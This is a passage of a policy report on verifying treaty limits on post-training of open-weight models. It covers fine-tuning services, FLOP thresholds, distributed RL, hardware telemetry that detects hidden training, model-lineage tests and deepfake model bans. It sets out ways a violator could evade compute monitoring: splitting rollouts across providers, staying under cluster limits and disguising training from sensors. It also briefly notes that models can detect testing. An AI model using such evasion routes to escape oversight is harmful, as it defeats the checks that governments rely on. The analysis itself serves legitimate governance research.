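Each monthly job is well below the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would require a report, but the customer's running total passes that threshold in the sixth month. Keeping a separate total for each customer would also resolve the earlier case of 5,000 customers sharing one copy of a base model, because each customer would count as a small project.

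Reaching these figures with a small model is expensive. In July, Tinker's price for training Qwen3-8B rose to $0.44 per million tokens. At that price, 10^22 FLOP of LoRA updates would cost about $140,000, and reaching the draft's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million. Thinking Machines has since announced price cuts, but a customer near either threshold would still have a large account that the company could easily identify.

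The count is a minimum because it misses work done elsewhere. A customer could generate rollouts on another company's chips and send only the training data to Tinker. This would hide a third of the FLOP in the example if every rollout were used once, and much more if the customer threw most rollouts away. A regime could narrow the gap by making providers add estimated FLOP for any training text that their own servers had not generated.

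A total for each customer also doesn't show how much training a model has received, since several customers can train it in turn. Tinker could track the model's total while the model stays on its servers. Every saved model has an address that can be used to start a new run, and another customer can use it if the owner supplies an access token. The company could carry the saved model's FLOP total into each new run.

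The record ends when someone downloads the weights. To continue it, a regime could require each export to carry a signed certificate naming the base model and the FLOP added so far. Other services would either refuse to train a derivative without a certificate or treat it as already at the cap. This would take little compute, but the register would show who was building on whose work, which companies often keep secret.

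Certificates would not record what a model had learned from another model's output. Axios reports that Thinking Machines trained its open-weight model, Inkling, from scratch but used data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final phase. A register that tracked only weights would show no connection between Inkling and Kimi.

Providers would need a law requiring them to report usage totals for named customers before they could do so. Thinking Machines' terms allow the company to share information derived from customers' usage only in aggregated or anonymous form. The company can disclose confidential material when the law requires it, but must warn the customer first if the law permits a warning. A government would have to forbid the warning if its investigation depended on surprise.

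An inspector could check a service's figures against its cloud provider's records. Thinking Machines runs at least part of Tinker on other companies' infrastructure, so those companies have their own records. Chip-hours set an upper limit on how much training took place, though DeepSeek's run showed that they are a poor guide to the actual amount. If a service reported more FLOP than its chips could have performed, or only a tiny fraction of what they could, an inspector would have reason to investigate.

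### A list of permitted algorithms

OpenAI's fine-tuning customers can run only the methods OpenAI has built, so its service already enforces a list of allowed methods. If the Technical Body in MIRI's draft removed a method from its whitelist, OpenAI could stop all its customers from using that method by deleting the option.

Tinker would have to give up some of its flexibility. Thinking Machines could accept only requests that named an approved formula. Less drastically, it could require custom formulas to run on its own servers, as Tinker already allows for some of them. The company could then read each formula before approving it, if customers had to submit readable code.

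This would affect researchers most. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* lists early users at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research, whose projects included theorem proving and chemistry. The student in the earlier example could test the new RL algorithm on Tinker today without showing anyone the formula, so Thinking Machines could not tell whether it was hosting prohibited research. If customers had to submit their formulas, the student would have to show an unpublished idea to a company that trains models itself.

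A list of formulas also covers only part of what makes training effective. The customer still chooses the tasks, how many attempts to make at each, and which attempts to keep. For instance, a service might receive examples with written hints like Cursor's as ordinary text with an ordinary formula.

### Reviewing graders and data

OpenAI has both the grader and the tasks, so it could review them before a job starts. Tinker's customers keep their graders. For example, the software tool retrain can train on Tinker or on local chips, and either way it loads the dataset and scores the answers on the customer's machine. A rule requiring customers to hand over their graders would be easy to comply with when the grader is a short program. It would be much harder for a company like Cursor, which runs its rollouts inside copies of its own product.

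A grader can also contain the information a customer most wants to protect. In OpenAI's demonstration, the instructions to the grading model include the fictional company's whole internal security policy. A bank's grader for loan decisions would contain its lending rules, and a drug company's might describe what it hopes a molecule will do.

The training data raises legal problems as well as commercial ones. Thinking Machines' standard terms forbid customers from uploading legally protected information, including health information. The hospital in the earlier example would need a separate agreement with the company before sending clinical notes. It would also need a further legal basis for letting an inspector read them.

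Automated review could reduce the number of people who see this material. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previewed a system that looks for risks across several interactions while keeping a promise not to retain the customer's content. OpenAI developed it for the use of finished models. A provider might adapt it to training, but an inspector who doubted a decision could not check data that the provider had deleted.

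Reviewers enforcing a halt would also have to judge whether a set of coding tasks will make a model more capable in general, which is harder than spotting instructions for making weapons. Even the model's developer may learn this only by training on the tasks. Screening for safety has limits too, because data that looks harmless can still change a model in unwanted ways. Reviewing every job would therefore expose many secrets for an uncertain benefit. Review makes more sense for runs near a compute limit, where there are few customers and each run matters more.

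### Testing the finished model

Testing the trained model measures the result of training directly, without requiring anyone to see the grader or the data. Both designs allow this because both companies store the trained weights and can run them. Tinker can encrypt an exported model so that only recipients the customer chooses can open the file, but Thinking Machines could test the model before encrypting it.

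The test would add little computing to a large run. A test with 5,000 tasks and 10,000 tokens per answer would take about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP on Kimi K2 Thinking, or 0.03% of a training run at the draft's reporting threshold. Small jobs would bear a heavier burden. The same test on Ergo would use about a quarter as much computing as the hospital's whole fine-tuning run.

Expert testing costs far more than the computing. Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and misuse, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) concludes that the release was unlikely to add much to the risk from existing open-weight models. Nobody could do all this for every customer's model. A regime could require a short automated test of each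 model, and a thorough examination only if the customer's training exceeds a certain amount or the test gives a surprising score.

OpenAI's existing screening covers safety, but a halt would also require measuring general capability. Running the same tests on the fine-tuned model and its base model would show how much the training had added. This would catch small but very effective runs that FLOP thresholds miss, such as the $20 *s1* run. However, customers would find out whether their model passed only after paying for the training, and the regime would need a rule for what happens to models that fail.

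### Keeping the weights

A provider that keeps the weights can enforce such a verdict by refusing to run the model. OpenAI can do this with every model its customers have trained. Tinker could do the same if it ended downloads and ran all its customers' models itself, as it already does for those who want it. Its customers would then lose much of what attracts them to open-weight models, because their products would depend on one company's prices and plans, as the products of OpenAI's customers already do.

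Custody is much less useful when the base model is public. The customer still has the data and the grader, and can repeat the training on another copy of the base model or distil the hosted model into a new copy. Custody still adds delay and expense, and the delay matters most for long runs that few others could repeat.

A fine-tuning service has complete custody only if the base model is private too. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that customers could train Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small on Tinker about a week before the company planned to publish its weights. During that week, anyone who wanted to train the model needed Thinking Machines' cooperation. The company has proposed using hosted fine-tuning more widely as a stage before release, so that outsiders can study and adapt a model while the company decides whether publishing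 the weights is safe.

After a company publishes a model's weights, the licence is its only remaining means of control. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) claims to bind anyone who downloads the weights or a modified version, and requires them to obey export controls. But the company cannot see what they do with the weights, and someone has already posted a copy of *Inkling* on Hugging Face that has no connection with the company.

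### Moving to another supplier

The obvious objection to all these duties is that customers can rent chips and train the model themselves, or use a service in a country with no such rules. Leaving is already fairly easy. Fireworks publishes a guide to moving from Tinker. Together AI's training server software accepts the same basic commands as Tinker, according to its *API Reference*, and supports full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. A customer using retrain can switch between Tinker and local chips without writing a new training program.

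For small models, leaving the service may even save money. Huynh, writing on the blog of the cloud company Beam, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as the chips alone for models that customers could run themselves. He finds Tinker cheap for large mixture-of-experts models and occasional experiments, because the customer does not have to pay for a whole cluster. The customers who can leave most easily are therefore those with small models, whose training adds least to the frontier. Without the service, someone who wants to train a trillion-parameter model has to rent dozens of chips and keep them working together.

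This advantage is shrinking as AI agents take over the work. In a demonstration that 凤凰网 describes, Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on its own. It wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and corrected its mistakes in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. The Qwen model's prediction error fell by about 15%. Managing a large cluster is harder, but a regime should not rely on small companies remaining unable to do it.

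How much a customer can avoid by leaving a fine-tuning service such as Tinker depends on the rules for chips. If cloud companies that rent out large clusters must also identify their customers and count their training, a customer who leaves Tinker still faces checks, though these give less detail about the data. MIRI's draft would have this effect for clusters above 16 H100s. If the rules cover only fine-tuning services, a determined customer can avoid them by renting chips and doing some engineering work, and the rules would mainly affect people who had no reason to hide.

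Strict duties could reduce oversight by driving away customers whose training a provider would otherwise see. Few companies would move their training to avoid an identity check or a token count, since both resemble ordinary billing. Many more would move to avoid handing over a grader that contains their trade secrets. To keep customers on services, regulators should therefore require identity checks and token counts for everyone, and reserve reviews, full tests and custody for the largest runs. They could also require a provider to report when a customer closes an account shortly before reaching a limit. Inspectors could then start with the customer's name, the base model and the FLOP total.

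A fine-tuning service abroad is harder to regulate than chips rented at home. It needs only the public weights and enough chips, and customers anywhere can send it their data over the internet. The United States and China, which together host much of the industry, could each impose obligations on their own providers. They could also forbid their own companies to buy from a service in a third country, but a small customer could ignore the ban with little chance of discovery. Denying the service large numbers of new chips would limit how many such customers it could supply.

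## Could inspectors detect post-training done elsewhere?

Someone who trains a model without a fine-tuning service still needs chips. A run as large as Cursor's work on Composer 2 takes thousands of them, and inspectors could probably find a data centre of that size. A run near the post-training cap in MIRI's draft treaty needs far fewer, so it would be harder to find. Reinforcement learning (RL) adds a further difficulty because much of its computing is text generation, which the treaty permits. Inspectors could also examine finished models, but they would learn more about which base model someone used than about how much training they added.

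### The 16-chip limit

Article V of the draft requires every "covered chip cluster" to be in a facility that the government has declared and inspectors monitor. A set of chips is covered if it has more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Each government would have 120 days to find and register its covered clusters.

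Scher and colleagues chose this limit to fit the treaty's FLOP thresholds. At the speed they assume, which they call realistic but optimistic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP, about 73 days to perform 10^23 and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a cluster just under the limit could therefore pass the reporting threshold and then the post-training cap in less than three months. Either would violate the treaty, but inspectors would not be monitoring the cluster. The limit gives much better protection against new models above 10^24 FLOP than against post-training above 10^23.

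RL would usually take longer. At the efficiency estimated earlier for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 16 H100s would need about 167 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 4.6 years to reach 10^23. Newer software uses chips more efficiently, so the actual times probably lie between these figures and MIRI's.

The memory limit may matter more than the limit on speed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, takes up 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, so it would not fit in the memory of an unmonitored cluster. The smallest version of Ergo would fill only about half of that memory. The memory limit also reduces the number of newer chips that an owner can keep without monitoring. Nvidia's H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so an owner could keep at most nine, which would need 13 days to reach the reporting threshold.

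Large data centres are easy to find because of their buildings and power consumption. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate one with about 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen chips fit in two servers and use no more electricity than many ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues considered a limit of eight but chose 16 partly because lower limits become increasingly impractical to enforce.

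A run's size determines which of these categories it falls into. The next table shows how many H100s a trainer would need to finish a run in 90 days, first at MIRI's assumed speed and then at R1-Zero's efficiency.

| Run | FLOP | H100s at MIRI's speed | H100s at R1-Zero's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | 10^22 | 2 | 30 |
| Post-training cap | 10^23 | 13 | 300 |
| Cursor's work on Composer 2 (estimate) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2,300 | 53,000 |

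Intelligence services could probably find the site needed for a secret project on Composer 2's scale, but they might well miss the site needed for a run at the cap.

To find small clusters, governments would depend mostly on records and investigations. They could examine distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips. The draft calls for them to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor chip sales but does not require a register of every chip. Each government would also have to convince its rivals that it was not hiding a cluster of its own, and domestic records alone would not be enough.

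### Why RL is hard to recognise

In pre-training, all the chips do the same kind of work. They process text, calculate how every parameter should change and exchange the results many times an hour over very fast connections. An inspector who measures power or network traffic can look for a distinctive pattern on every machine.

In RL, one group of chips generates rollouts and another updates the parameters. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, with a small group of training machines, a larger group that only generates text, and a separate cluster for grading. The machines that generate rollouts only run a model on prompts, as a chatbot company's machines do.

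Generation's share of the arithmetic depends on how many rollouts the trainer discards, ranging from a quarter if every rollout is used once to more than half if many are discarded. Even at a quarter, generation takes most of the time because it uses the chips less efficiently, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). If the cap covers rollouts, which is the better reading of the draft, inspectors have to count computing that looks like permitted use on the chips.

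*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes how RL training still differs from serving a model to customers. Customers send requests at unpredictable times, while an RL trainer launches them in planned batches. The trainer draws tasks repeatedly from the same collection and wants the whole batch to finish quickly, whereas a chatbot company wants each customer to get a fast answer. Most importantly, a company serving customers usually runs the same model for a long time, while an RL trainer changes the weights repeatedly.

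None of these signs is conclusive by itself. A company that tests its model or generates a dataset also sends large planned batches, often with several attempts at each task. Changing weights are better evidence, but power sensors don't measure them, so inspectors would need access to the software or a way to check which model produced a given text.

### Training over distant machines

In an RL system, the chips that generate rollouts exchange little data with the chips that update the model's parameters, so they do not have to be in the same building. In 2025, Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, separated them when it ran RL on QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). The company updated the parameters on its own cluster, while volunteers around the world generated the rollouts on whatever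 chips they had.

Each round used 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 problems in mathematics or coding. After each round, the company sent out the new weights, a 62-gigabyte file that took 14 minutes on average to reach all the volunteers, who meanwhile kept working with slightly outdated weights. In earlier tests on a small model, rollouts from weights up to four steps old had not slowed learning.

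The experiments lasted two weeks. The volunteers' machines did about four and a half times as much computing as the central cluster, so an inspector who found only the cluster would have found less than a fifth of the total. If the rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens and every round took 22 minutes, that total was roughly 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would be above the draft's reporting threshold and below its cap.

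The model's scores rose only slightly, from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a coding test, and its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive RL that QwQ-32B had already received, so the result is not strong evidence that distance harmed the training.

Cursor used distant machines for a commercial model more than thirty times larger. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that the production run used chips in three regions, with rollout clusters in the United States and Europe. The rollout clusters needed no direct connection to the training cluster. After every step, Cursor uploaded the weight changes to ordinary cloud storage, and each rollout cluster downloaded them. Although the model has about a trillion parameters, the changes were only a few gigabytes, because one RL step alters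 the weights so little.

Other researchers report similar savings. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a way to send exact weight updates with about a hundredth of the usual communication. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports RL over geographically scattered chips with no loss of accuracy. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a live run over the public internet and experiments in which several sites share the work of updating the parameters.

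This makes network traffic less useful to inspectors. The average connection in INTELLECT-2 carried about 0.6 gigabits per second, roughly a fortieth of the bandwidth at which the draft treats separate servers as one cluster. The draft would still cover such a network, because its definition includes any chips that work together, but inspectors would have difficulty finding out that the chips were doing so.

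Article VII would let inspectors limit the bandwidth between groups of chips in declared facilities, so that a group could answer prompts but not join a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warned that such limits might stop working if companies changed how they develop AI. RL appears to be such a change. A bandwidth limit would still obstruct pre-training, but a group of chips that can serve customers can usually generate rollouts too.

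In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) treats distributed training as one of the main ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Possible responses include a memory limit for unmonitored clusters, which the draft already has, and a lower cap on their size. A lower cap would bring many more owners under monitoring, including some who had never trained a model. Internet providers could also look for suspicious transfers, though Barnett doubts this would work against a competent adversary.

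Distributed RL is easier to detect at the step that updates the model. INTELLECT-2 and Composer 2 both ran their updates on dedicated training machines, which did work that sensors can recognise. A trainer who trains on most of the rollouts also does most of the arithmetic on those machines.

### Telling training from inference

Three studies from 2026 tested whether an outsider could distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) without access to the data or weights. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a classifier to identify training, which was right 98.2% of the time. It detected between 43% and 87% of the hardest disguised workloads, which were of a kind it was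 not trained on. When disguised training was spread over several chips in one server, it detected at least 99.6%, which matters because serious training of large models needs several chips.

This method depends on genuine readings. A cloud company can take them from machines it controls, but the owner of a private data centre controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an owner would require chips whose readings nobody can alter.

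An external sensor avoids some of that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the parameters. Detection rates for the hardest disguise ranged from 48% to 88%, but rose to at least 98% with an extra rule that looked for this dip. The tested disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even an imperfect sensor would make violations more expensive.

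*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what the owner's declared work looks like, rather than what training looks like, and raises an alarm at anything else. Kimpson recorded a chip's supply current while it was idle, while it read prompts and while it generated text. The monitor compared each new five-second window of current with those recordings and raised an alarm if three out of five consecutive windows were unusual. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

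Kimpson tested the method on one chip and a model of only 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading open-weight models. The method also needs an accurate initial recording. If the recording is faulty, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the monitor afterwards.

| Study | Measurement | Main result | Hardest disguised training | False alarms |
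|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings, nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | 3.06% of permitted work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Not comparable |
| Kimpson | Current probe, one H200 | All 188 hidden episodes detected | At least 99.9% of windows detected | One in 8.8 hours |

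False alarms would be a serious problem at scale. If a data centre had 10,000 chips doing only permitted work, an error rate of 3.06% would flag about 306 of them at each check. Kimpson's rate would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour. Inspectors could not investigate every alarm, but they could look for alarms that occur on many chips at once or persist on the same chips for hours. This approach would suit the search for large runs, which keep many chips busy for weeks.

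None of the three studies lists RL among the types of training it tested. Their methods would probably work on the chips that update the parameters, since that step is much the same in RL as in other training. If a classifier labels the chips that generate rollouts "inference", it is correct, but an inspector could not tell from that label that the generated text is being used for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that training and inference may become harder to separate as the two converge.

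Inspectors might do better to check whether a rollout machine's model stays the same. Jaghouar and colleagues needed such a check because they could not trust their volunteers. Each volunteer's software saved a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations while it generated text. Prime Intellect then repeated the calculations with the correct weights and compared the results. This was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. Producing the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%.

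Inspectors could use the same method at a declared site, and Article VII already provides for rerunning declared work. If a company says it is serving an unchanged copy of Ergo, fingerprints from random requests should match Ergo's published weights. One RL step changes a model very little, so inspectors might need to compare results over days or weeks. A match would be strong evidence about the requests they checked, but they would also need to know that the company had declared all its work.

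These methods apply only where inspectors have access. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of 20 ways to govern the use of AI models, finds that commercial platforms already have many of the necessary tools, but that coverage is much weaker for models on private machines and for capable owners who refuse to cooperate. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly a chip completes set tasks and uses its memory, without relying on security features in the chip. Its methods can reveal an anomaly but do not prove what the chip was doing.

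### Evidence in the finished model

Most trainers eventually use or publish their models. Inspectors who obtain the weights can compare them with those of released models. Finding similar numbers in the same positions suggests that one model was derived from the other, because a derivative model starts with the base model's weights. Models that different companies trained from scratch should not match in this way.

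The comparison should be clearest for LoRA, which adds γBA to each original table W. An inspector who subtracts the public W is left with γBA, which has a rank of at most 16 if the trainer used rank 16. Apart from small rounding errors, all 16.8 million differences in the earlier example can then be computed from just 131,072 numbers. Ordinary full fine-tuning would be very unlikely to produce that structure.

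Full fine-tuning leaves a less clear trace. The small updates in Composer 2's RL suggest that a model stays fairly close to its base during that stage, but Cursor had already trained the model at length on next-token prediction, which can change the weights more. A treaty body would need to measure how often a comparison gives the wrong answer after training on that scale before using the result to accuse anyone.

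If a company keeps the weights and only sells access, inspectors can compare its model's answers with those of the suspected base model. This is weaker evidence than comparing weights, because a model trained from scratch, such as Inkling, may resemble another model whose output it learned from. A similar size is also a clue. Composer 2, for example, has the same numbers of total and active parameters as Kimi K2.5. But matching sizes do not prove that one model was built from the other, because anyone can train a new model to a published design.

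The strongest public evidence that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5 is Cursor's own technical report, which names the base model and explains why Cursor chose it. A company that was breaking a treaty would probably not disclose this, so an inspector would need a right to examine the weights. Neither the EU's one-third test nor California's law gives that right to someone who only suspects that a company has modified a model.

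Knowing the base model also doesn't tell inspectors how much training someone added. They can't infer FLOP from the change in the weights, because a few efficient updates can alter a model as much as a long run. A lineage test could confirm that a company had built on Kimi K2.5, but the company could truthfully reply that this is legal below the cap. The test would be more useful for checking whether the base models declared in a register of derivatives are the real ones.

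Evaluations might reveal undeclared post-training. If a model performs much better than its base model but its owner has declared little training, inspectors have reason to investigate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists this among 28 ways to verify a halt on AI research. The paper notes that researchers cannot yet predict well how much a given amount of compute or data will improve a model, and that some models can now detect when they are being tested. An unexpected score therefore cannot prove a violation.

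The training runs described so far show that a single test score would be unreliable evidence. The $20 *s1* run used 0.25% of the reporting threshold and nearly doubled its base model's score on a mathematics test. INTELLECT-2 used perhaps four times the threshold and gained 2.2 points on a similar test, less than one extra problem out of 30. An inspector who judged by scores alone would have suspected *s1* rather than INTELLECT-2.

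Composer 2 is an even clearer example of post-training that published scores might not reveal. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual was almost the same as Moonshot's published figure for Kimi K2.5, although Cursor's training had probably far exceeded the draft's cap. On Cursor's private test, the gap was 25 points. To detect such training, inspectors would have to run both models themselves, with the same tools, on many unpublished tasks in the subjects the trainer had most reason to improve.

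### Scher's catalogue and three kinds of violator

Scher, who also worked on the draft treaty, considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state running a secret project with professional security and hidden data centres. The second is a known company that usually obeys the law, such as OpenAI, DeepSeek or Prime Intellect. The third is a small independent group, such as academics who object to the ban.

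The catalogue covers restricted research, which is only part of the problem. An oversized run with an old RL method would violate the FLOP cap without any new research, so a reviewer who looked only for new algorithms would miss the violation. Many of the catalogue's tools would help detect both kinds of violation. Scher groups them by where inspectors would use them, but the table below compares the most relevant ones by violator, based on the access and cooperation each tool requires.

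| Mechanism | State's secret project | Known company | Small independent group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Useful, because a large project involves many people | Strong | Weak, because few people know |
| Intelligence gathering and inspections | Best available, especially for large sites | Useful as a check on declarations | Weak unless the group attracts attention |
| Resident auditors and automated code review | No use outside declared sites | Strong | Useful only if the group has declared itself |
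| Monitoring of declared chips | Keeps the project off those chips | Strong | Useful if the group rents a large cluster |
| Tests of finished models | No use while the model is secret | Useful if inspectors get access | Useful if the group publishes the model |

If a state did the post-training, inspectors would depend mainly on people reporting it. Scher suggests rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international body could also demand inspections at short notice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can already demand such inspections of each other, and the inspected state can't refuse, but no member has ever done so. Governments might be equally reluctant to accuse a rival of training a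 model in secret, especially if their only evidence was an unexplained test score.

A known company is the easiest of the three to check. Inspectors know where its offices and main data centres are, and it has employees and records, as well as customers it could lose. Auditors could work on site full time, as US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read the company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would learn few trade secrets. The difficult part is proving that the company submitted all of its code and ran the version it submitted. Chip monitoring would help, because auditors could compare declared runs with activity on the company's machines.

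Small groups are the hardest to find and the least able to make a strong model. Scher cites an estimate that developers used less than eight H100-equivalents of computing capacity to make about half of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models. Eight is half the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. A small group might still reveal itself by publishing its results, as researchers who oppose a ban on principle may well want to do.

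AI agents would weaken the detection mechanisms that depend on people. A secret project now needs human experts, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Once agents can do most of the research, a project might have only a handful of people who could talk to an inspector or a journalist, and inspectors would have to rely almost entirely on finding its chips.

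Scher therefore particularly values reading the code of every training run in monitored facilities. A state or a small group might discover a better RL method on hidden chips, but it would need far more computing to apply the method to a leading model. If most large clusters are monitored, anyone using one for this would have to show the method to an inspector. The check would not catch a state with its own large hidden data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem for any agreement of this kind.

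## What has happened when governments and platforms acted against open models?

No government has yet tried to stop people from post-training open-weight language models. The closest precedent is image models fine-tuned to make sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) or images of child sexual abuse. Hosting sites and lawmakers have acted against both uses. Companies with lawful businesses to protect have mostly complied, but existing copies of the models have survived and many small websites have kept operating. Open-weight language models became the subject of a political fight in 2026, but neither the United States nor China appears to have restricted their release by early December.

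### Deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face

Civitai is a website where people share image models, most of them derivatives of a few open-weight base models such as Stable Diffusion. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted the models there that carried the label "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times, an average of about 430 times each. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of them in that last month. One of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. The label doesn't show what people made with a model. Only 77 models had the tag "nude", but the word "sexy" appeared in 14.5% of the tags.

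Four in five of these models were LoRA adapters. The early versions of Stable Diffusion have only about one billion parameters and run on a gaming computer. Training an adapter for one person's face takes hours at most. A gaming chip that performs 10^14 operations a second would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^22 FLOP, the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, so a compute limit would never cover this kind of post-training.

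Civitai at first encouraged the makers of these models and had a "celebrity-creator leaderboard", according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). In 2025 Civitai banned all deepfake content of real people. Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media reported that payment companies had pressured Civitai.

The ban had no effect on copies that people had already downloaded. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, citing Maiberg, reports that about 5,000 of the models soon reappeared on Hugging Face. If the two counts are comparable, that is about one in seven of Civitai's celebrity models. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual material made without the subject's consent, but the site depends on reports and moderators to find it. Other models may be on smaller sites or private computers, where nobody can count them.

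Nobody seems to have published a count of models or downloads from after the ban, so it is unknown whether overall use fell. Some decline is likely, because people who would have found a model by searching Civitai now have to know where else to look, and the makers have lost a large audience. But the models had been downloaded at least 14.9 million times before the ban, and those copies still work.

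### The EU's ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the EU's AI Act, and they began to apply on 2 December. The first bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. The second bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for purposes such as criminal investigations and authorised testing.

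A company may not put a system on the EU market if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. The same applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards, such as refusal training or filters. If users get around the safeguards, the company must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it distributes the system. The regulation mentions open-source releases here, presumably because a developer cannot update copies that other people hold.

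Who is responsible for an open-weight model depends largely on the clause about modification. The original developer may be liable if a prompt alone can make the model generate a fake nude of someone, but probably isn't if a user has to retrain the model first. The regulation doesn't specify how much retraining is "significant", so it is unclear whether training a LoRA adapter, which takes little work, would count.

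Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the result as a new system. Even a tiny fine-tune can count under this rule, because liability depends on what the system produces. The EU's one-third test for general-purpose models also makes some modifiers responsible, based on how much computing they used.

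Civil-society groups disagreed about how far this liability should go. AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else misuses their system. It feared that broader liability would hamper open research and leave the market to a few large companies. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) called for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well. Its researchers had searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, 46 of them women. Eight women appeared in fake sexual images that were still online. The other results were weaker evidence of harm, such as a link to an undressing app beside a politician's biography or an old search entry.

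The ban does little about private use because it penalises use only by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home and shares it with nobody is probably outside this ban, though they may be breaking criminal law.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the prohibitions, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The European Commission also wrote to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the day the prohibitions began to apply to ask how they keep people from finding nudification apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

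Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. The one site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), so an EU authority could probably reach its operator more easily than the operators of the other sites.

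In tests of ten sites using an AI-generated picture of a person, none rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude version for free. The tests suggest that the main safeguard was a checkbox where users confirmed they had consent. They don't prove that the sites broke the law, because the person in the picture was invented and therefore not identifiable. At least two sites sent the photos to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The sites also relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google.

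A survey on the first day cannot show how well enforcement will work, but it suggests that authorities could start with the companies that supply a site's network services, advertising and search traffic. They can reach these companies even if they cannot reach an anonymous operator abroad. But they cannot withdraw the model the site runs on, and an operator who lost access to one hosted copy could run another.

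### UK criminal law

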